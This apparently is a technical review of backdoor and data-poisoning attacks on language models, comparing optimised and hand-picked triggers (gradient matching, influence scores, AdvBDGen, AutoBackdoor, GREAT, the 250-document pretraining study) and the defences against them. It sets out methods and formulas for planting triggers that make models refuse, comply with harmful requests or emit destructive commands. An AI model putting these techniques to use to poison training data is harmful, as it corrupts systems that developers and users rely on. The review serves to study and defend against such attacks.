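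The other two tasks show the same gap. One attack tried to make a model fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 concealed examples, it succeeded in nearly 20% of samples. The other attack tried to make a German-to-English translation model turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". Plain poison worked every time with more than 30 examples, while concealed poison worked a little over 40% of the time with up to 150, counting repeats. The researchers had also relaxed the rule for this task, so the concealed examples could still contain "coffee".

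A fairer test of the second-order gradient would compare it with other poison that omits the trigger phrase, such as the same sentences with random or hand-picked words in its place. Wallace and colleagues don't report such a comparison. In their two published examples for the iPhone task, the search replaced "Apple iPhone" with "Microsoft iPad" and "George Billboard", and a person could easily have thought of at least the first. Poison can therefore work without naming its trigger, but it isn't clear that writing it requires gradients.

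The concealment is also limited. The published sentiment examples contain ungrammatical fragments, and their labels are false because they began as negative sentences. Someone who reads them may well become suspicious, even if a search for the title finds nothing.

Wallace and colleagues plotted the model's representations and found that, before poisoning, many of the concealed poisoned examples were farther from sentences containing the trigger than ordinary training examples were. Similarity between the two in the model's representations, which could let training on one affect the other, therefore can't fully explain why concealed poison works.

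### Choosing examples with a word-count model

Wan and colleagues attacked models of up to 11 billion parameters trained on many tasks at once, for which second-order gradients required too much computation. They selected poisoned examples from existing text instead of writing them. To get enough candidates, they automatically replaced names in ordinary datasets with the trigger phrase, then scored each result and kept the best.

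The score comes from a much simpler classifier, which gives every word or short phrase a weight and adds the weights up. If s is the total for a text and x_T is the number of times the trigger appears in it, training on that text with the label "positive" gives the trigger's weight w_T the gradient

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^s).

A large negative value means training will push the trigger strongly towards "positive". A text that mentions the trigger once and is already clearly positive, with s = 3, gives −0.05. A text that mentions it three times and looks negative, with s = −2, gives −2.6, which is over fifty times as large. By this measure, good poisoned examples repeat the trigger and look as unlike their label as possible.

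Wan and colleagues turned this into a score that needs no gradient:

φ(x) = Norm(count of the trigger in x) − Norm(P(positive | x))

Norm rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1, and the probability comes from a surrogate model that the attacker trains. In the version with false labels, the method picks very negative texts and labels them "positive". In the clean-label version, it picks texts that are labelled positive but that the surrogate rates as negative. Many of these were labelling errors in the original data, which the researchers removed by hand, and the remaining texts were often only marginally positive.

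The experiments used Tk-Instruct models, which are instruction-tuned versions of T5, trained on ten datasets with roughly 500 examples from each. Five of the datasets contained poison, and the models were tested on thirteen other tasks involving sentiment or abusive language. With "James Bond" as the trigger and 100 falsely labelled examples, about 2% of the data, the models misclassified 92.8% of negative inputs. With correctly labelled ("clean-label") poison, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400.

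We can't tell from these figures what the scoring contributed, but Wan and colleagues also compared it with choosing examples at random, using 100 falsely labelled examples each time. Random examples did better on the sentiment tasks, at 83.8% against 69.2%. Scored examples seem to have done better on the tasks about abusive language, at 70.7% against 37.7%. The paper prints those last two figures in the opposite order, but the surrounding text only makes sense if they are swapped.

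Four of the thirteen test tasks concern sentiment and nine concern abuse. If each task counts equally, the averages are about 70% for scored examples and 52% for random ones. The advantage is real but depends on the mix of tasks, and an attacker interested only in sentiment would have done better with random examples. The 70% average is also well below the 92.8% reported elsewhere for the same number of examples. The researchers may have used a smaller model here, or the difference may come from the variation they saw between training runs.

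How widely the poisoned examples were spread across tasks involved no optimisation, but seems to have mattered at least as much. In a separate experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, and they varied the number of tasks that shared 756 poisoned examples. With two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points that the unpoisoned model lost on the same inputs. With 36 tasks, they fell by 43 to 46 points. With 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across runs.

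### Strengthening words that already lean towards a label

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) edits the attacker's examples instead of selecting them. It optimises the poisoned text and the trigger together, because the trigger is a list of ordinary words that the edits tie to the target label.

For each word w, the attacker counts the training examples that contain it, f(w), and the share of these that have the target label, p̂(w). If p₀ is the target label's share of the whole dataset, the bias of the word is

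z(w) = (p̂(w) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f(w)).

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and "really" appears in 100 reviews, 60 of them positive. Its z-score is 0.1/0.05 = 2. If the attacker inserts "really" into another 30 positive reviews, it appears in 130, of which 90 are positive, and the score rises to 4.4. A model trained on this data is more likely to associate "really" with praise.

In each round, the attacker uses a language model to generate candidate edits, each of which replaces a word or inserts one between two others. He discards any edit whose new word has a probability below 0.03 under this model, and any that changes the sentence's meaning too much by a standard similarity measure. From the words in the remaining edits, he picks the one that could reach the highest z-score and makes every edit that introduces it. He then repeats this with a new word, changing at most 35%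 of the words in a review. To activate the backdoor later, he edits his input in the same way, adding as many of the listed words as will fit.

Gupta and colleagues tested BITE on BERT in a strict clean-label setting, with 1% of the training set poisoned, or 69 reviews on SST-2. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Attack | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech | Emotion in tweets |
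| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bible style | 17.0 | 55.3 | 20.8 |
| Sentence structure | 30.9 | 78.3 | 33.2 |
| BITE, using only the attacker's examples | 32.3 | 63.3 | 30.9 |
| BITE, using the whole training set | 62.8 | 79.1 | 47.6 |

When BITE used word counts from the whole training set, it succeeded twice as often as the best competing attack on SST-2 and clearly more often on tweets, but the difference on hate speech was within the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. An attacker who can count words only in the examples he contributes loses most of the advantage, and on two of the three datasets he would have done better with an attack that uses a fixed sentence structure.

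Editing a third of a review could change its meaning and make some of these successes spurious, but this can't account for much of the 62.8% of film reviews that BITE flipped. In human ratings, BITE scored 0.78 for preserving the original label. The style attack scored almost the same, 0.80, but flipped only 17.0% of film reviews.

Gupta and colleagues left rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers out of their comparison because, they say, these reach a saturated success rate. Comparing attacks that look natural is reasonable, but it means that BITE's advantage is over other disguised triggers, and the researchers accept that a crude trigger would succeed more often. The main results also lack a version of BITE that inserts randomly chosen words, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from choosing words by z-score and how much from using many words at once.

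### Matching gradients in pretraining

Fine-tuning data is small enough for a single example to matter, but in pretraining the attacker's text is a tiny part of billions of tokens. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tried to make optimised poison work in pretraining, as a defence for dataset owners. The owner plants a secret in the dataset, and can later show that somebody trained a model on the data because the model has learned the secret.

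The secret is a prompt of random tokens followed by a response of random tokens, and the complete sequence never appears in the training data. Instead, the owner writes texts p that maximise

cos(∇ loss of the secret response given the secret prompt, ∇ loss of p),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights of a surrogate. This is close to the rule implied by Wallace and colleagues' single step, except that the cosine ignores the length of the gradients and considers only their direction. To get around the problem of discrete tokens, Bouaziz and colleagues give each position an adjustable mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They tune the mixtures by gradient descent and draw real tokens from them at the end.

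They then pretrained models from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. For a 360-million-parameter model with 0.003% of its training tokens poisoned, they report a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴, the probability that a model not trained on the data would do as well by chance. Their simpler baseline, which inserts pairs of tokens from the secret prompt and response into random text, reached 10⁻⁴ at best.

A p-value this small makes the effect sound stronger than it is. The test used four secrets with one-token responses and checked whether each response was among the model's top 20 predictions. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20, and four hits in four tries give a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. That would be excellent evidence that someone used the dataset, but an attacker usually needs the model to produce the payload, and a response can be in the top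 20 without being produced.

Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better than gradient matching, just as plain poison had outperformed concealed poison in 2020. The gradient-matched poison is also poorly disguised. A published sample is close to gibberish and repeats several words from the secret prompt, and a standard quality filter classified every poisoned text as low quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that such filtering may remove poison before a model trains on it, which earlier studies of pretraining attacks had not examined.

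The poison transferred between model sizes. Poison made on a model ten times as large as the 135-million-parameter victim gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 8 × 10⁻⁴ for poison made on a model of the victim's own size. All the models shared a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not claim the poison would work with a different one.

### Scoring each example by its influence

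An influence function estimates how some output of a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Researchers mostly use it to trace behaviour back to the data, and *IF-GUIDE* (2025), for example, uses it to find and suppress examples that make a model toxic. An attacker can use the same estimate to find examples that make his backdoor stronger. The effect of an example x on his loss is roughly proportional to

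−∇L_adv · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is the training loss on the example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The one-step method has the learning rate where this formula has H⁻¹. The inverse matrix makes the estimate describe where training would eventually settle after the change, instead of where it would be one step later. Computing it for a large model is impractical, so researchers use further approximations.

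The Infusion attack (Rosser et al., 2026) uses influence functions to pick training examples and then alter them. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects in language models shrink as training goes on. The same paper cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting a language model's training examples.

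### Why the best examples do not make the best set

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of optimised against random poison. They kept the trigger, payload, clean data and poison budget fixed, and varied only which examples from a pool of 800 or 900 received the trigger and payload. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 3% to 80% across three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B.

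One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, one made it answer with a destructive system command, and one made it agree to harmful requests. The main comparison used two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones. Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest numbers that made the attack work at all, so the choice of examples probably matters less with more of them, such as the 40 that Qiang and colleagues used. Still, an experiment that picks its poisoned examples at random only once could easily over- or understate how well an attack works.

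The table gives the ASR in per cent. Every method except the one in the first row trains the model on many candidate sets and keeps the set that gives the lowest attacker's loss, so the attacker needs enough compute for all of these training runs. TRAK is similar to the influence function but takes less compute, and the version used here also favours examples that the model represents similarly to triggered prompts.

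| Method | Training runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random set, mean result | 1,500 | 4 | 39 | 28 | 24 |
| Gradient dot product | 10 | 19 | 58 | 0 | 26 |
| Influence function | 10 | 38 | 52 | 0 | 30 |
| TRAK variant | 10 | 42 | 47 | 31 | 40 |
| TRAK variant | 1,500 | 58 | 68 | 41 | 56 |
| Random sets, best one | 1,500 | 39 | 76 | 52 | 56 |
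| SAILS | 1,500 | 72 | 92 | 67 | 77 |

With 1,500 runs each, influence ranking and random search tied on average, though random search won on two of the three backdoors. With ten runs, the gradient dot product, the quantity behind the one-step method, barely beat the average random set and failed completely on the compliance backdoor. Influence ranking did better on SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, where TRAK reached 54% with 1,500 runs and random search levelled off at about 45%.

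These scores seem to go wrong because they rate each example separately and add up the results. For the refusal backdoor, Muhamed and colleagues built a set one example at a time, trying every possible addition. Two examples gave an ASR of 0%, three gave 33% and four gave 76%. The four individually strongest examples reached only 49% together, and four copies of the single best example achieved nothing.

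Raising TRAK scores further can even weaken the attack. When the researchers enlarged SmolLM's pool from 900 to 50,000 examples, the TRAK scores of the chosen sets rose but the ASR fell from 36% to 16%. They also swapped tokens in a poisoned example to raise its TRAK score, sometimes doubling it, much as Wallace and colleagues had done to lower L_adv. The ASR rose from 38% to 69% for the refusal backdoor, but stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two.

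SAILS, their own method, learns to predict the strength of a whole set of poisoned examples. The attacker first trains the victim on each of 500 random sets and measures the attacker's loss. A small language model then learns to predict that loss from the text of the examples, and ranks 500,000 new sets. The attacker trains the victim on ten of these, mostly the top-ranked ones, adds the results to the predictor's training data and repeats the process.

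The 77% in the table slightly overstates SAILS's performance because it uses the best variant of the method for each backdoor. Choosing sets by ranking alone gave 67%, 88% and 62%, an average of 72%, still far above 56%. SAILS also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the researchers could fine-tune only through an online service. With two poisoned examples and 200 training runs, it reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best random set.

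This is good evidence that optimisation can beat random choice, but the attacker has to be able to train the victim model, or a similar one, hundreds of times. At about three minutes a run, 1,500 runs take roughly 75 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The advantage is also fragile. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat random ones on six of nine other models for refusal and compliance, but on only four for the command backdoor. When the researchers doubled the clean data without adding poison, the ASR fell to 0% under their usual training procedure, but reached 71% in some runs with the small random batches that most developers use.

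For refusal, the strong sets tend to contain short, open-ended requests that call for a long answer, and to cover unrelated topics. An attacker could choose such examples by hand, without any training runs. In a larger version of the experiment, with nine poisoned examples, Muhamed and colleagues added a penalty to TRAK for choosing similar examples. TRAK then reached 76% on refusal, close to SAILS at 80%, but only 49% on the command backdoor, where SAILS reached 69%.

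## Training a language model to write the triggers

Most of the attacks described so far put the same trigger into every poisoned example. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a tester would have to guess the trigger. It is easier to find in the training data. If 2,000 prompts begin with the same sentence, a program that counts repeated phrases will find it, however natural it sounds. The defender can then delete those examples or, if the model has already learned the backdoor, train it to respond properly whenever the sentence appears.

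An attacker can avoid the repetition by giving each prompt its own trigger. The triggers must share a feature that a model can learn but a reader won't notice. A person would struggle to write thousands of them, but a language model can do it quickly. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* used a language model partly because a spelling checker would have caught its other trigger, which replaced letters with lookalikes. Researchers have since tried more unusual designs. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a trigger made of several short strings spread over a conversation, and a backdoor that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

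### Choosing the right synonyms

*Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021) trains a program to hide a trigger in the choice of words. For each word in a sentence, the program lists substitutes with the same part of speech and the same sememes, which are basic units of meaning. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the program then uses learned weights on the word embeddings to give each option a probability, and uses these probabilities to decide whether to replace the word and with what. If ten words have three substitutes each, the sentence has 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions with roughly the same meaning.

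The attacker trains this program together with the victim model. According to *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), the program keeps changing its combination of substitutes until the victim predicts the target label for the rewritten sentences. Meanwhile, the victim learns to recognise the combinations. The resulting trigger is a pattern of ordinary words, none of which has to appear in every poisoned example.

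Learning the substitutions seems to make the attack much more successful. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports an attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 of 92.25% with learned substitutions and around 59% without learning. It mentions the second figure only in passing, so the two set-ups may differ. The paper's proposed defence, which looks for words that don't fit their context, lowered the learned attack's ASR by only 2.69 points.

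Joint training is the attack's main limitation, because someone who only contributes data would have to use a surrogate.

### Poisoning preference data

In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) train a generator to rewrite whole prompts, for an attacker without access to the victim's weights. They argue that synonym substitution is too restrictive because it leaves sentence structure unchanged, and that translating a prompt into another language and back could undo the substitutions. They call their work the first automated trigger generation for large language models. Qiang and colleagues had published GBTL eight months earlier, but it finds one trigger for all prompts.

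AdvBDGen attacks direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that trains a model directly on pairs of responses. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model gives a response, and π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the frozen copy.

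To poison a pair, the attacker rewrites the prompt x to include a trigger and swaps the labels of the two responses. The dataset already contains the harmful response that the annotators rejected, so the attacker doesn't have to write one. The victim model then learns to prefer harmful responses when the trigger is present.

Attacking free-text generation is harder than flipping a sentiment label because the payload is a different text for every prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested the same constant trigger on both with 5% of the data poisoned, and it reached 94% on classification but only 63% on free text.

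### A generator and two classifiers

The generator trains alongside two classifiers that try to tell its triggered prompts from ordinary ones. The strong classifier is Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters, and the weak one is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion. The generator has to write triggered prompts that the strong classifier recognises and the weak one misses.

The strong classifier stands in for the victim. If it can learn to recognise the triggers, a victim of similar size can probably learn to respond to them. The weak classifier is meant to rule out obvious triggers. When the researchers left it out, the generator put the same words, "to the general public", in front of different prompts. Without the weak classifier, a constant string is an easy solution because it barely changes a prompt's meaning and any classifier can detect it.

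The generator's score for a rewritten prompt combines three quantities. The similarity s is the cosine between the embeddings of the original and rewritten prompts, and is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing. The other two are the classifiers' errors, d_strong and d_weak. Each is |y − f|, where y is 1 if the prompt has a trigger and f is the classifier's estimated probability that it has one. For example, if a prompt has a trigger and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1.

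Both the preprint and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 print the score as

S = s + α · d_strong − β · d_weak,

where α and β are weights. This formula rewards the strong classifier's errors, although the text says that the generator should minimise them and maximise the weak classifier's errors. The intended score must be

S = s − α · d_strong + β · d_weak.

Suppose α and β are both 1, and two rewritten prompts each have a similarity of 0.9. The strong classifier's error is 0.1 on prompt A and 0.7 on prompt B, and the weak classifier's error is 0.6 on A and 0.1 on B. The intended formula gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.3, so the generator learns to write more prompts like A. The printed formula gives A 0.4 and B 1.5, which favours a trigger that the weak classifier spots and the strong one misses. The mistake may be in the definition of d, since the printed signs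 would be correct if d measured how well a classifier does.

The generator learns from this score by DPO too, in a repeating cycle:

1. It writes two versions of each prompt.
2. Frozen copies of the classifiers, together with the similarity model, score both versions.
3. The version with the higher score becomes the preferred response and the other the rejected one, and DPO trains the generator on these pairs.
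4. The classifiers train on the generator's new output, and their frozen copies are periodically brought up to date.

This is online preference training, meaning that the pairs come from the current generator rather than a fixed dataset. It also avoids the problem of passing gradients through discrete tokens, which made GBTL's search so indirect, because training depends only on which of two finished texts scored higher.

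Given enough time, the weak classifier also learns to detect the triggers, so the attacker keeps the generator checkpoint with the widest gap between the classifiers' accuracies.

AdvBDGen's stated objective does not include the success of the backdoor, and no poisoned victim model is used to train the generator. The method relies on the assumption that a trigger that is easy to classify is also easy to install. GBTL relies on a similar assumption, that a word that works before poisoning will work better afterward.

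### What the generated triggers look like

In one version of the attack, the generator puts a short fragment in front of each prompt. Published samples include "to your health" for a prompt about a friend and "to their self-esteem" for one about employees. The fragments begin with "to", apparently because the attacker adds the same cue to every prompt and the generator completes the phrase. Many samples also repeat the original prompt, which Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute to the generator's lack of instruction tuning.

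Another version uses Mistral Nemo, an instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters, and produces fluent, informal paraphrases. The researchers told this generator to write triggered prompts in the third person and harmless paraphrases in the first. In all three published examples, the triggered prompt is a request on behalf of a friend. The researchers therefore chose much of this trigger themselves, and the training presumably made the generator apply it in a way that a model can learn.

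The harmless paraphrases keep their correct preference labels and are included so that a defender who can recognise machine-written text cannot simply delete all of it. The backdoor does not depend on these paraphrases, and altered triggers worked about as often without them.

### Success against constant and stylistic triggers

Pathmanathan and colleagues used BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts with responses ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the victim models on 75,077 examples, of which they poisoned 1 to 5% (about 750 to 3,750). The generator had been trained on a quarter of the same data. They tested the attack on 512 other prompts. The victim models were Mistral 7B, its instruction-tuned version, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

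The constant trigger was a neutral instruction to answer the question, placed at the start of each prompt. For the stylistic trigger, a capable model with no further training rephrased the prompts informally.

They measured harm with a reward model, a model trained on clean preference data to rate responses. An attack counts as successful if the triggered response scores worse than the ordinary one by more than a cutoff, set one standard deviation above the average difference for a model with no backdoor. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of responses from a model with no backdoor would count as successful attacks. The rates below should be compared with that figure, not zero.

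The table gives the ASR in per cent on Mistral 7B, before and after three rounds of safety training on a separate dataset of harmless responses.

| Share poisoned | Constant | AdvBDGen | Constant, after safety training | AdvBDGen, after safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 | 29 | 26 | 22 |
| 3% | 58 | 46 | 37 | 35 |
| 4% | 61 | 49 | 43 | 35 |
| 5% | 63 | 57 | 44 | 47 |

AdvBDGen's triggers trailed constant ones by 21 points at a 1% poisoning rate and by 12 points at 3%. The gap at 1% is larger than Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest when they call their triggers "just as effective" as constant ones, though slightly harder to install. GPT-4's ratings of the responses show a similar pattern, with 64% for the constant trigger and 53% for AdvBDGen at the largest poisoning budget. When the victim model was already instruction-tuned, 1% AdvBDGen poison achieved only 17%,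 about the rate expected from a model with no backdoor.

The generated triggers outperformed stylistic ones. Informal paraphrases from a model that was only prompted did not reliably install a backdoor at these budgets. After AdvBDGen's training, the Mistral Nemo paraphraser produced triggers with success rates that the researchers describe as comparable to the constant trigger's. This is good evidence that training the generator produces more effective triggers than prompting alone.

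Safety training weakened the constant trigger more than AdvBDGen's triggers at every poisoning budget, but AdvBDGen's were more effective afterward only at the 5% budget. Pathmanathan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two kinds of trigger are about equally resistant to safety training.

### Other victims and altered triggers

In the tests on Mistral 7B, the victim and the strong classifier were the same model, which favours the attack. In a more realistic test of transfer, triggers from a generator trained with Mistral 7B also installed backdoors in Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the attacker does not seem to need the victim itself. The attacker still needs a model of similar size, and the researchers trained the generator on six workstation graphics cards.

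Once the backdoor is in place, the generator can supply new triggers for it. The researchers generated 100 versions of each test prompt, and about 40 to 60% of them worked, compared with 10 to 20% for the stylistic paraphraser. Making the generator's word choice more random produced more varied versions, but fewer of them worked. At the lowest level of randomness, 61% worked but only 10% were distinct. At the highest level, 46% worked and 99% were distinct.

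The researchers also altered one trigger by hand. It still worked after they removed the repeated text around "to their self-esteem", and after they replaced the noun with another that suited the prompt. A version that mentioned cars, which were unrelated to the prompt, failed. The victim model seems to have learned a relation between the trigger and the rest of the prompt, but the evidence comes from only one prompt.

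Fixed triggers may be more flexible than this comparison implies. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that different trigger words in different positions still produced the payload. Souly and colleagues had found that strings similar to their trigger did not work, so this flexibility probably depends on the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept that constant triggers tolerate some changes, but argue that the attacker has no systematic way to find the variants that work. The attacker would need a variant only if a defender had disabled the original trigger.

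### Removing the backdoor

In the researchers' test of trigger removal, the defender has already found some triggers, attaches them to clean prompts, and trains the model to prefer the harmless response. If the trigger is constant, finding it once is enough. With AdvBDGen, the researchers attached each discovered trigger to its own prompt and to similar ones, so that the training would be relevant.

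The generated triggers kept much more of their effect than the constant one, even when the defender had found 1,000 of them. The preprint gives 1,000 as the number used to poison the model, but it also gives a poisoning rate of 5% for the victim model in this test, which would be about 3,750 examples. The defender may therefore have missed most of the triggers.

A defender with 1,000 examples could also train a 7-billion-parameter classifier on them and use it to find the rest, because AdvBDGen is designed to write triggers that a classifier of this size can learn to recognise. Pathmanathan and colleagues do not list this defence.

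The conference version adds latent adversarial training, a defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger. An algorithm disturbs the model's internal representations to push it towards harmful output, and the model learns to respond safely anyway. This greatly weakened both AdvBDGen and constant triggers, and Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the two then performed about equally well.

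A likely reason is that varied wording only helps against defences that work on the text. All the triggers have to lead the model to the same behaviour, and may do so through a similar internal change. The 2026 pruning paper's own backdoored models showed evidence of such a change, processing harmful requests as if they were benign when the trigger was present. Latent adversarial training can target that change directly, although it often makes a model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

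### An agent that writes the whole attack

Word substitution and AdvBDGen both train a trigger writer against an objective. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) only prompts a capable language model, as the Oracle-LLM attack did, but automates far more of the work. Its agent receives a topic, a type of trigger and the desired payload, and proposes a phrase that would look natural in questions on the topic. It then writes complete instruction-response pairs and launches the fine-tuning.

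The agent also reviews its own pairs, checking that the trigger fits naturally and that the response contains the payload without straying from the instruction. It keeps the pairs that pass, revises those with small faults for up to three rounds, and discards the rest. These checks improve the text but don't optimise the attack, because the agent doesn't test triggers on a trained model and use the results to choose better ones.

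The triggers also differ from AdvBDGen's, which are specific to each prompt. In one scenario, the phrase "fast food" makes the model recommend McDonald's. It can activate the backdoor in many questions, and ordinary users will type it without knowing it is a trigger. The other two scenarios involve false statements about a subject and biased reviews of scientific papers.

Li and colleagues' results for biased recommendations do not support their claim that their backdoors are more effective than handcrafted ones. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B with 10, 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples. AutoBackdoor had the highest ASR in only one of these twelve tests, where it led by 0.34 percentage points. With 50 examples on Mistral-7B, a fixed prefix reached 94.9% and AutoBackdoor 74.1%. With 200 examples, which made up 20% of the training data, both AutoBackdoor and the fixed prefix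 exceeded 90% on all three models.

The agent's advantage was stealth. Its poisoned data scored 5.00 in every test, while the rival attacks scored between 2.00 and 3.70. The agent also saves the attacker from writing examples, which may matter more in practice than a few points of attack success rate.

### Anger as a trigger

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines prompting with a mathematical selection method. The attack is meant to make a model give harmful answers to violent requests when the user sounds angry. Any angry sentence should activate the backdoor, including one the attacker never used in training.

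The researchers first had GPT-4.1 write 4,700 angry sentences for training and 560 for testing. By default, a language model tends to repeat the same few expressions, so they systematically varied the topic, situation and style. People checked 470 of the training sentences and judged that about 97% of these expressed anger.

To choose which sentences to use, the attacker then turns each one into an embedding and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings differ most. Keeping only the top ten directions removes much of the variation due to topic and particular words. A clustering algorithm sorts the sentences into K groups, and the attacker takes the sentence nearest the centre of each. He attaches these sentences to violent prompts in the preference data and swaps the labels of the responses.

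The selection minimises distances between embeddings so that the chosen examples cover the collection. Neither the writing nor the selection minimises a loss that measures the backdoor's success. Dutta and colleagues argue mathematically that central examples should have more influence on similar test inputs, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee the best attack.

The table gives their comparison of the method with random selection, as ASR in per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. "Many" means 100 different sentences when 1% of the data is poisoned and 2,000 when 10% is. SUDO is the fixed word from Rando and Tramèr's attack.

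| Triggers in the poisoned data | 1%, seen triggers | 1%, unseen anger | 10%, seen triggers | 10%, unseen anger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SUDO | 71.0 | 47.8 | 87.4 | 51.2 |
| One random sentence | 67.3 | 49.1 | 79.8 | 53.3 |
| One central sentence | 68.9 | 60.7 | 83.2 | 66.1 |
| Many random sentences | 66.6 | 62.4 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| Many central sentences | 69.3 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

The fixed word did as well as anything else on triggers from the training data. The selection helped with unseen sentences, where it beat random selection of the same number by 9 points at the smaller budget and 22 at the larger. On OPT-1.3B, a much smaller model, the difference at 1% was only about a point.

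The 22-point gap is a little puzzling because 2,000 sentences are over 40% of the collection, and a random sample of that size should already include most kinds of anger. Yet the random sentences did hardly better than they had with 100 sentences and a tenth of the poison.

The SUDO row also suggests that the backdoor did not cause all of the harmful answers. A model trained on that word had no angry triggers in its training data, but it still gave harmful answers to about half of the violent requests with angry sentences attached. The table has no row for an unpoisoned model, which would show how many of these answers come from safety training that was already weak.

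Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The strongest, which merges the weights of several models, reduced the attack's success rate on unseen triggers from 75.8% to 53.2%. This is a substantial reduction, although they call the defence only marginally effective. They suggest that future work use influence functions to choose stronger triggers. Muhamed and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that this would work, since poisoned examples that scored well individually often worked poorly as a set.

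## The case that hand-designed triggers are enough

In Dutta and colleagues' test, a fixed word did as well as any of the selected sentences on triggers the model had already seen. Crude triggers also worked better than AdvBDGen's disguised ones at most budgets. These results suggest that an attacker who only wants the backdoor to work could pick a trigger by hand and rely on the victim's training to teach it to the model.

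The argument is that training changes the model, at the victim's expense, until the chosen trigger works, whereas a trigger search has to find a word that works on a fixed model. The trigger therefore doesn't have to push the model towards the payload before training. The model only has to be able to distinguish it, and clean examples must not pair it with too many other answers.

On this view, a better trigger mainly reduces the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. If 50 examples are enough with an arbitrary word, a learned trigger can eliminate at most 50, and the attacker needs access to the victim model or a good surrogate to find it. If this is right, hand-designed attacks should need few examples, adding clean data should not raise that number much, and the choice of trigger should hardly matter.

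### 250 documents in pretraining

The best-known evidence comes from an October 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. The largest model therefore saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

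The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger and then randomly chosen tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers optimised neither the trigger nor the documents. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

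The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the amount of clean data made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's online service. An attacker could not have run a gradient search directly on that model, because the service doesn't give users the model's gradients.

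### What the near-constant count shows

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of this length instead of 250. The new result is good evidence that diluting the poison in a larger dataset does not protect a model, at least against this kind of attack.

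A likely reason is that the extra text, like the honest reviews in the "cf" example, doesn't contain the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. In a separate experiment with a language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This fits the idea that the attack's success depends more on training than on the trigger's wording.

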